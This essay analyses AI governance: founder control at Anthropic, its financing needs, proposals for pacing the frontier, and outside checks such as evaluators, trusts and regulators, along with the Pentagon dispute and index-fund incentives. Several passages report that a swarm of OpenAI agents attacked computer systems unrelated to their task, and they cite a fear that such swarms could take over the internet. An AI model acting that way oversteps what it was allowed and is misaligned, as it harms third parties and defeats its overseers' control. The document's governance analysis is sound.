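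A founder's votes can't force investors to buy new shares. The law professor Ann Lipton told *The Verge* that Anthropic's founders and trustees hold the power at the company, but that the real limit on their concern for society will be "the fact that Anthropic needs money" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*).

The prospectus listed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in October, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Mowshowitz put Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. Fortune reported that by early November, Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments of all kinds.

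Against this, Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the IPO. Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion in the IPO and $26 billion in a private sale of shares, bringing the total to about $238 billion. The remaining $657 billion, roughly, must come from future revenue or new financing, and it equals almost ten years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. The bills will come due over many years, and revenue grew by about 45% in that quarter, so the plan may well work, but only if revenue keeps growing quickly. That probably means releasing better models on time.

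Sharma argues that the authority to stop a release is of little use without the money to sustain the delay. He suggests that before approving a launch, a board should have its finance chief model a 90-day postponement, including the continuing computing bills and the missed promises to customers.

A rough version of that exercise is possible for Anthropic. Suppose its revenue would grow by 45% each quarter if it released models on schedule and stay flat if it didn't. This growth assumption is generous, so it probably overstates the cost of waiting.

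| Length of delay | Revenue on schedule | Revenue with the delay | Revenue lost | Lost revenue compared with $238 billion in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $24.4 billion | $16.8 billion | $7.6 billion | 3% |
| One year | $185 billion | $67 billion | $118 billion | 50% |

Anthropic can afford to hold back one model for three months. It would lose more in later quarters, because growth would restart from a lower base, but it wouldn't run out of cash. The founders' votes would be useful here, since investors might be angry but could do little about it. Those votes would help less in a year-long halt, because lenders, suppliers and prospective shareholders could refuse to keep financing the company without needing a vote.

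Founder votes can't cancel a lease either, or excuse Anthropic from the revenue targets that Google can attach to its funding.

Investors can also stay but pay less for their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some might discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. If the IPO price had been 10% lower, Anthropic would have had to sell about 109 million more shares to raise the same $81.3 billion. The founders would have kept control because new stock can't dilute their special share, though they and every other shareholder would have owned a slightly smaller part of the company.

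A company that needs a lot of money may change its rules to please investors. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School thinks OpenAI might try to alter its structure if that structure hurts its IPO. OpenAI's own leaders would be asking for the change, so investors would not need to win a vote.

OpenAI learned in 2023 that formal control can fail when money and staff are at stake. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that investors with no vote for OpenAI's directors put heavy pressure on them after they dismissed Sam Altman, and that most of those directors left the board when he returned. A founder with a majority of the votes would have been harder to remove than those directors, but would still have needed staff and money.

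Voting control also doesn't shield founders from pressure to keep up with competitors. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions might lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink their guardrails. Anthropic's prospectus supports this concern. Mowshowitz reads it as committing the company to few of its own proposals for slowing AI development unless the whole industry adopts them. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Seven founders who control the general vote and fear being overtaken may release a model as quickly as a board of investors would.

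### The founders' own shares

A founder also has a personal reason to avoid expensive safety decisions, because most of their wealth is in the company's shares. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the IPO price. If a delayed release reduced the share price by 10%, each would lose about $2 billion.

A founder bears any loss in proportion to his or her share of the equity. The table assumes that a safety decision reduces a company's value by $10 billion.

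| Founder | Share of equity | Founder's part of a $10 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Musk at SpaceX | About 45% | $4.5 billion |
| Zuckerberg at Meta | 13.4% | $1.3 billion |
| Each Anthropic founder now | About 1.4% | $140 million |
| Each Anthropic founder after giving away 80% | About 0.3% | $28 million |

When a founder's voting power far exceeds their economic stake, they lose less money by choosing safety because other shareholders bear most of the loss. Zuckerberg could give up $10 billion of Meta's value and lose only $1.3 billion himself. But he would also bear only 13.4% of the loss if a reckless release ruined the company. A smaller stake weakens the founder's financial reasons both to hurry and to be careful, so the argument depends even more on the founder's pride, fear, conscience and ambition.

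The Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity is some evidence of good character, and it reduces what they personally gain from a high share price. But they still have an interest in the price. A founder who plans to fund vaccines or AI safety research with the shares can give more if the price rises, and might feel better about pursuing revenue because the money will go to a good cause.

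### A careless founder gets the same protection

Every legal step in the argument applies equally to a founder who doesn't care about safety. Investors who thought a release was reckless could not replace the directors or force a sale of the company. They might sell their shares or refuse to buy more, but that could be slow and might not stop the release.

Sonnenfeld and Tian, among the warmest defenders of founder control, accept that it suits only some companies. They compare the results of dual-class companies to a barbell, with great successes at one end and disasters at the other, and attribute much of the difference to the controller's judgment and character. An investor can tolerate this spread by owning shares in many companies, because the successes may pay for the disasters. People who might die in an AI catastrophe can't diversify this way. Founder control could therefore be a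 reasonable bet for shareholders and a bad one for everyone else, even if the average founder is as careful as the average board.

A founder's sincere belief in safety doesn't guarantee that they would put it ahead of profit. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively. Founders who are sure that the world is safer with their company in the lead can treat almost any commercial advantage as a safety measure. It is very hard for outsiders to distinguish these founders from those who would accept a large loss for safety until a decision clearly requires one.

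Daniela Amodei wrote in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take" the company's progress toward its public purpose "on faith". The report, which closes with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, gives outsiders more to examine than most founders offer, but Anthropic chose the measures and assessed its own progress.

Outside shareholders who concluded that Anthropic was neglecting its mission would have trouble doing anything about it. Sharma reports that, under the filed trust agreement, shareholders can sue to enforce the agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that much throughout the lawsuit. The founders' special share doesn't count toward the total, but 10% is still around 1.2 billion shares, worth about $100 billion at the IPO price. The same threshold applies whether shareholders want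 faster releases or want Anthropic to keep its promises.

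## The case for a check held by neither founders nor investors

Founders and investors both own part of the company whose models they would be judging, and neither group answers to the people those models might harm. A third view is therefore that someone outside both groups should be able to stop a dangerous training run or release, whichever group controls the company. The first reason is competition, because even a founder with every vote at one company doesn't control how fast its rivals move.

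### The statements of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

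The leaders of three rivals replied within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, in a post that Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

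Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei thought limits on the pace of AI development would need an agreement among developers in democratic countries, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. He also wanted democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the companies as saying that none of them can slow down alone. This is a fair reading of Amodei's plan, though Musk and Hassabis offered little more than general agreement.

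Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with calls for a coordinated approach, writing that every lab has "the ability to take its own actions" to train its models safely, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He said Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months without first asking its rivals to do the same. David Sacks, a former Trump official who opposed a slowdown, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government.

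Anthropic later did so to a limited extent. On November 30, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment work, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, so the company may still have been speeding up overall despite the delay.

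### How far one company can slow the frontier

Suppose the leading developer is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival and delays its next model by *D* months. If the rival keeps its pace, it reaches the same capability *L* months after the leader would have. The delay therefore slows the frontier by:

**min(D, L)**

If the leader waits longer than *L* months, it loses its place without slowing the frontier any further. A delay by a company in second place doesn't slow the frontier at all.

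Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The table is based on the assumptions that the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and that American companies as a group are eight months ahead of China's.

| Who delays | Length of delay | Slowdown of the frontier | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
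| The leading company | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | Still 6 weeks ahead |
| The leading company | 12 months | 3 months | 9 months behind its American rival |
| All American companies | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months behind China's best |
| Every developer | 12 months | 12 months | Unchanged |

An agreement among American companies raises the limit on how much they can slow down without being overtaken, from one company's lead to the whole country's. Amodei wrote in his September essay that slowing down by more than the American lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Voting control doesn't change this limit. Musk, who holds 86% of the votes at SpaceX, can stop its training runs but can't slow those of other companies.

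The formula simplifies the race. A rival might speed up because it can win the leader's customers, or slow down because it has fewer of the leader's models to learn from. The formula also describes only the general level of capability. A company that holds back a badly aligned model prevents the harm that model would have done, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack by containing its own agents better, and Zuckerberg is right that no agreement is needed for that. Competition makes a stronger case for an outside check when the danger comes from the whole industry's speed, as it does if AI systems improve their successors faster than anyone can test them.

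Founders may not be free to make such an agreement. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business within a week of the statements, alleging an illegal agreement between competitors. Zuckerberg had cited competition when he declined to join, and Constantin (2026) noted in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that the plaintiffs were making the same argument. A public authority that ordered every developer to slow down would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal.

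An outsider would also have less to gain from the order in which the companies finish. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The last row of the table shows that the leader keeps its lead if everyone delays. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as having the advantage that developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position. He may be sincere about the danger, but the leading company should not decide how long the others wait.

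### A person with the power to stop

*Who Can Say No?*, a proposal by Martin McKee of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and three researchers in Sweden, defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time to change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. By this definition, someone who can only publish a warning has no control.

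The plan starts with the company keeping a written record of every consequential decision. Before anyone acts, the record has to state who decides, who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. It has to cover releases and also earlier choices, such as which incidents the staff classed as minor. The public would see a summary that names the person responsible for the decision, but only the supervisor would see who objected, so that junior employees could object safely.

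The supervisor would be an independent team working inside the company, with an employee's access and a short published list of things it could halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the list include training runs above a set amount of computing power, releases above a set level of capability, and agents operating outside a sealed test environment. All participating companies would pay into a common fund for the supervisors. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The person with the power to halt work would not report to the chief executive, who could not dismiss them.

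For each new generation of models, the company would also publish how long the models took to build and how long an independent team took to finish a review whose contents the team had fixed in advance. A long review doesn't show that a model is safe. But if build times shrink while review times don't, unresolved problems from one generation carry over into the next, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call review debt. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but understood its significance only after an audit in July.

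Anthropic has taken a simpler approach to the same problem. It promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. A fixed wait is easy for outsiders to verify, but it ends whether or not the reviewers have finished. The rule in *Who Can Say No?* instead delays the next step until reviewers have completed specified tests and either resolved the remaining doubts or openly accepted them.

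Rosenbacke and colleagues at first ask companies only to publish this information, because that would cost a company little and reveal nothing about its models' capabilities. The power to stop would come later, through a contract that took effect once enough companies had signed, so that the first company to sign would not fall behind alone. They admit that a company facing an expensive stop could leave the contract, and that lasting supervision will need a law. They also disclose that three of the four work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so those three could benefit if companies adopted the plan.

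### The standard for a checkable answer

Companies can easily express support for human control without changing anything. To prevent this, Rosenbacke and colleagues require four things in any answer about who can stop a model:

- the name of a person who owns the decision, not a committee or a job title;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
- a number that someone else can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
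- a stop that someone has used, or tested in front of independent observers, or a plain statement that neither has happened.

A company that has never stopped anything can still pass if it admits this. A high number of stops may mean that problems are getting through earlier checks, so it isn't necessarily a good sign.

OpenAI comes closest to passing. Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee at its foundation, the committee's power to halt releases is documented with a date and a signed agreement, and Kolter has testified to two formal requests for delay. OpenAI would still need to say whether it delayed those releases. *Who Can Say No?* states that no laboratory has described anyone outside the company who can stop anything. That overlooks this committee, unless its members don't count as outsiders because they sit on the company's board.

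Anthropic's account of the Mythos Preview release doesn't say who made the decision, so it doesn't meet the first requirement. Anthropic's training delay has a stated length of six weeks, but no outsider had the power to require it. Zuckerberg's statement about Muse, as ABC News reported it, gives only a rough length for the delay and doesn't identify who ordered it.

### Comparing the outside checks

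Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation already exist. The main alternatives are embedded evaluators, a special share held by the state, and a regulator that licenses models.

Embedded evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). They would examine training methods as well as finished models, and report incidents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. He had compared them to bank supervisors, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for pay, can move from asking questions to giving orders, and can freeze a product. Anthropic's plan gives evaluators none of these powers.

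A golden share is a special share that gives a government a veto over specified company decisions, even if it owns almost none of the equity. The United States obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker. That share covers decisions such as moving the headquarters and closing plants. A similar share in an AI developer could require the government's consent to a model release or a change of control.

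A licensing regulator would apply the same rule to every developer. Amodei has proposed modeling one on the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests and approves aircraft in the United States. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals by members of Congress, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the release would be delayed if the regulator did nothing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

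| Check | What its holder can block | Who chooses the holder | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose trust | Usually nothing directly, but it can replace directors | The trustees, after the founders helped choose the first ones | Trustees rely on the company's account of the danger |
| Foundation supervised by attorneys general | A release, through its safety committee | The foundation's own directors; voters elect the attorneys general | Its directors also govern the company, or want a higher share price |
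| Embedded evaluators | Nothing; they can only report | The company, unless a law says otherwise | Evaluators soften their findings to keep their access |
| Supervisor under a contract | A published list of training runs, releases and uses of agents | An independent body that doesn't yet exist | The company leaves the contract |
| State-held special share | Whatever the share's terms list | The government in office | Officials trade their consent for favors |
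| Licensing regulator | Any step that needs a license | The government, within limits set by law | Officials depend on the industry for expertise and future jobs |

A trust, a foundation or a special share can restrain only the company it belongs to, so competition still limits how far that company can hold back. A regulator can restrain every developer in its country at once. Embedded evaluators would help, because companies are more likely to accept a common limit if someone can verify that their rivals comply.

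The checks also differ in whom they answer to. A purpose trust serves a goal instead of particular people, so it has no beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect that goal. The attorneys general of California and Delaware answer to voters, but those two states contain about 0.5% of the world's people. Even a federal regulator would not answer to people in other countries.

### Trustees without expertise or staff

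An outsider with the power to stop a release must also be able to recognize a dangerous one. Anthropic's trustees are not AI safety specialists, so they may have to rely on the company's staff to judge the danger. Embedded evaluators could give the trustees an independent source of information if they reported directly to them.

OpenAI's foundation has acted on this problem. In September 2026, it appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former Anthropic trustee, as a director, Stokel-Walker reports. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The foundation now has two directors who don't sit on the company's board, Christiano and Kolter, which is the number the agreement with California required.

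Outsiders may also need the support of the company's workforce, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023. An independent review later found that the directors dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. Employees have therefore never had to choose in public between supporting their chief executive and acting on a specific, documented danger. They might side with the outsiders in that case, although many would lose money by doing so.

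### Capture by those who appoint or pay

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He said the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, had a similar worry that OpenAI directors who serve on both boards may be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

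Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. By that test, embedded evaluators are a weak check as long as the company can end their access. But public officials can fail too. The FAA, Amodei's model for AI regulation, let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people.

Large companies might also welcome regulation because it burdens their smaller competitors. Sacks warned that the September statements could be a bid for this advantage. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that supervision has fixed costs that the largest developers can absorb most easily, and suggest lighter rules for less capable models.

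*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize several competing private bodies to certify developers, instead of relying on a single regulator. Developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models. If one certifier became captured or incompetent, the government could turn to others. But the scheme is voluntary, so a founder determined to avoid supervision could stay out and accept the legal risk.

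Amodei opposes the exchange that Ball offers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that following AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that liability can't ensure safety by itself. Under their position, courts remain a second check if the regulator fails, because they can still hold a company responsible for a model that officials approved. Developers would also have less reason to volunteer, but that matters little if the law compels them.

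### Slowness and blocked benefits

Ball objects to a central regulator mainly because he thinks it could not adapt quickly enough. He gives the example of legal thresholds written before developers learned to improve models through extensive training in reasoning. Those thresholds would have missed the resulting models, which were plainly at the frontier. He prefers regulating companies and their practices, which change less often than their models. Congress faces a similar difficulty. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, but Amodei thought a swarm of agents might become able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

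A supervisor with enough power can also wait too long to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had taken many smaller steps, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. To reduce this risk, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act. They also propose allowing a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend.

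Adding an outside veto blocks some good models as well as bad ones. In the earlier example of independent judgment, one person deciding alone had a 15.9% chance of releasing a harmful model and the same chance of blocking a beneficial one. If an equally good outside judge must also approve the release, the first chance falls to 2.5%, but the second rises to 29%. This tradeoff is worthwhile when the harm would be permanent and the delay temporary. For a medical model with little capacity for harm, the delay could lead to deaths. As with a board, the improvement depends on the outsider having separate information.

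### A veto in the hands of the state

A government might fail to use its power to stop a model, or use it for the wrong reasons. When Amodei published his September essay, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A president who held that view would probably not have blocked a release. By November, the White House was recommending embedded evaluators across the industry, in an accord that Amodei cited with approval. The White House had changed its policy within weeks and could change it back.

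Misuse is the more serious objection to a special share, because the officials who hold it need not follow the procedures that bind a regulator. In September 2025, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the Trump administration made clear it would use its veto, The Wall Street Journal reported. The share's terms covered plant closures, so this was not an abuse, but it shows that a government can also use a power it justified on national security grounds to protect local jobs. At an AI developer, officials could withhold approval of a harmless model until the company accepted the military's terms or changed how its models answer political questions.

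A licensing law can make this harder by listing the permitted reasons for a refusal, requiring officials to publish their reasons and giving the company a quick appeal to a court. Lawmakers could also put an expiry date on each refusal, as a sunset clause does for a founder's special votes, so that officials would have to justify it again. These limits would slow the regulator, and a company with good lawyers could exploit them to release a dangerous model. An emergency stop lasting a few weeks, with court approval for anything longer, would let the regulator act quickly while giving officials less to bargain with.

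## Would outside shareholders ask for less safety or more?

The argument that founders protect safety from investors holds only if investors would otherwise weaken it. So far, outside shareholders have rarely asked an AI company for either less safety or more. Most of their requests concern voting rights, pay and avoiding fights that could lose the company customers. But investors can weaken safety without asking, because managers who fear a fall in the share price may cut corners.

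### Profit forecasts and workplace injuries

Some of the best evidence of this comes from ordinary workplaces. Financial analysts publish forecasts of large companies' profits, and a company that falls slightly short can lose much of its value. eBay missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share, and its share price fell 22%.

Companies that only just reach their forecast are the most likely to have strained to do so. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), Caskey and Ozel compared injury rates at these companies with rates at companies that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. Their records came from the US workplace safety regulator for 2002 to 2011 and covered injuries serious enough to need time off or professional treatment. The sample contained 35,350 yearly records of individual workplaces at 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers'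 *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reported that about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at the others. That is 46 more injuries per 10,000 workers, or an increase of about 12%. After Caskey and Ozel controlled for other differences, the gap was between 5% and 15%. Bad management alone doesn't easily explain the pattern, because companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries than companies that just met them.

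*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes the likely causes. Injuries rose when companies cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and when output per worker increased, which suggests that people were working faster or longer. The link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts, since governments often refuse bids from companies with poor safety records. Unions, insurance costs and government customers each made injuries harder for managers to overlook. For an AI developer, legal liability or customers who avoid careless suppliers might have a similar effect.

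A developer close to its revenue target could similarly shorten a model's testing without any investor asking. Founder control might help, because a founder with most of the votes can miss a forecast without fearing dismissal. But Caskey and Ozel sorted companies by how close they came to their forecasts, not by who controlled them, so their results don't show that founder-controlled companies are safer.

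Analysts can also make companies safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates and managers who were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because analysts can set targets that tempt managers to neglect safety and still ask them difficult questions about it. The benefit was larger at companies with weak internal governance. If that carries over to AI, investor scrutiny would be most useful at companies whose directors can't restrain the chief executive, including some founder-controlled ones.

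### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense cut off Anthropic for refusing to remove two restrictions on the use of its Claude models. Investors stood to lose a lot of money, so their reaction is a direct test of whether they would trade safety for revenue.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the military prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and couldn't see directly how the military used the model.

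That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude couldn't yet be relied on for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
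| February 24, 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses |
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth tells defense contractors to stop doing business with the company; OpenAI announces its own classified deal |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives formal notice that it is a "supply chain risk" |
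| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| April 8 | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation while it hears the case |
| August 27 | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | The appeals court upholds the designation under a different law, by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

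Hegseth had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that could have compelled Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin in California thought this threat undermined the government's case, because using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Her ruling struck down the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one designation.

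The appeals court reviewed a parallel designation under another statute and reached the opposite view on retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought Hegseth could reasonably fear that an overly restricted model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. The request for a rehearing was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By then, Anthropic had kept its restrictions and defeated the broadest penalties, but it had not regained its place as a Pentagon supplier.

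### What Anthropic's investors wanted

Investors mainly asked Anthropic to calm its dispute with the Pentagon. Seven people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, 2026) that investors had repeated their support for the company while asking it to find a solution. The investors mainly wanted to prevent a ban on Claude across all Pentagon contractors. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq discussed possible solutions with other investors, and some investors contacted people they knew in the administration.

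Some investors were frustrated that Amodei had antagonized officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Others thought he couldn't be seen to give in, because he would alienate employees and the customers his refusal had attracted. Those investors now saw business reasons for keeping the restrictions as well as principled ones.

Mathews (2026) interviewed six Anthropic investors for *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but said America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected Anthropic to gain from the dispute and said Amodei had done the right thing either way.

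Larger backers were quieter. *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Investors' silence is hard to interpret, because one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked for it and another feared that speaking up would make matters worse. A group of values-led investors did support Anthropic openly in a brief to the appeals court, described in Chambers' *Norton Law files amicus brief in DC Circuit*.

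None of these reports identifies an investor who demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses. A request to settle could still have weakened Anthropic's restrictions, because the Pentagon said it would settle only if the company removed them. Investors may have hoped for a deal that kept the restrictions. That hope looked reasonable because OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company's agreement with the Pentagon prohibited both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

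On March 5, Amodei apologized in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) for a leaked internal post about the dispute. He promised to supply the military at nominal cost while it switched to other models, but he kept both exceptions and announced that Anthropic would sue.

Anthropic's executives estimated that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and make raising money more expensive, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. They were seeking help from the courts at the time, so they had reason to stress the damage. The Pentagon contract was worth only about 1% of annual revenue, and the company's annualized revenue had just risen from $14 billion to about $19 billion in a few weeks.

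Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand more than eight months before its founders got their special votes. Founder voting control therefore can't explain the refusal, and the case counts against the claim that a company needs such control to keep an expensive commitment.

The behavior of Anthropic's private investors is limited evidence because they were unusual. They had bought into a company that advertised its concern about safety, and many early ones had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Public shareholders might be less patient. They bought the stock in the IPO less than two months after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, but by then revenue was growing quickly and the founders had their extra votes. Public investors have not yet had to respond to Anthropic losing customers because of a safety commitment.

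### Owners of the whole market

Index funds own shares in nearly every large listed company, so if one company harms the others, the funds lose money on the others. This gives them a reason to care about safety that a founder lacks. The law professor Madison Condon made this argument about climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). An investor with shares in almost everything may gain when an oil company cuts its emissions, even if the company's own profits fall. In *Systematic Stewardship* (2022), Jeffrey Gordon argued that funds should use their influence to reduce shocks to the whole economy, because owning many companies protects a fund from the failure of any one of them but not from these shocks.

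Suppose that releasing a model is worth 100 to its developer but is expected to cost other listed companies 150, perhaps because criminals will use it to attack their computer systems. A founder who owns 13.4% of the developer and has no other investments gains 13.4 from the release, and so accepts it. A fund that owns 5% of every listed company gains 5 from the developer but loses 7.5 on the others, a net loss of 2.5, so it rejects the release.

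More generally, an investor who owns a fraction *a* of the developer and a fraction *b* of every other listed company gains:

**100a − 150b**

The investor opposes the release only if its stake in the other companies (*b*) is more than two thirds of its stake in the developer (*a*). A fund with 5% of the developer would need to own more than 3.3% of the other companies to oppose it. Amazon, which owns about 14.6% of Anthropic, would need almost 10%, so its interests are much closer to the founder's here.

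Index funds also have less to gain from racing. If one listed developer releases a model early and takes customers from its listed rivals, the fund's gain and loss cancel out. The fund gets nothing in return for any extra danger the hurry creates, whereas the founder of the winning company still comes out ahead.

The law professor Roberto Tallarita answered this argument in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), again writing mainly about climate change. A firm that manages index funds also manages many other funds with different holdings, and it owes duties to the investors in each one. Suppose one of its technology funds owns 5% of the developer and 5% of a few companies that would bear only 20 of the 150 in damage. That fund would gain 4 from the release. The manager can't easily sacrifice that fund's investors to help those in the broad index fund. Tallarita also argued that a diversified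 portfolio bears only part of the damage companies do to society.

Directors may not be free to follow an index fund's wishes either. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a shareholder argued that Meta's directors should protect diversified investors from the harm Meta did to their other investments. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that company. An ordinary board that rejected the release would have to justify the decision by its effect on the developer, though a public benefit corporation's directors would have more freedom.

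Neither the founder nor the index fund counts harm that never affects share prices. The table adds two releases to the first example and keeps the same stakes of 13.4% and 5%.

| Release | Developer | Other listed companies | People, outside share prices | Founder's result | Index fund's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly harms other companies | +100 | −150 | 0 | +13.4 | −2.5 |
| Mainly harms people | +100 | −50 | −1,000 | +13.4 | +2.5 |
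| Helps other companies but harms people | −20 | +200 | −1,000 | −2.7 | +9.0 |

In the second row, both owners approve a release that does far more harm than good. In the third, the developer expects to lose money, perhaps through lawsuits, while other companies profit from using its model. The founder would hold the model back, but the fund would want it released. This case may be fairly common in AI, because investors in the whole market hope AI will raise profits everywhere.

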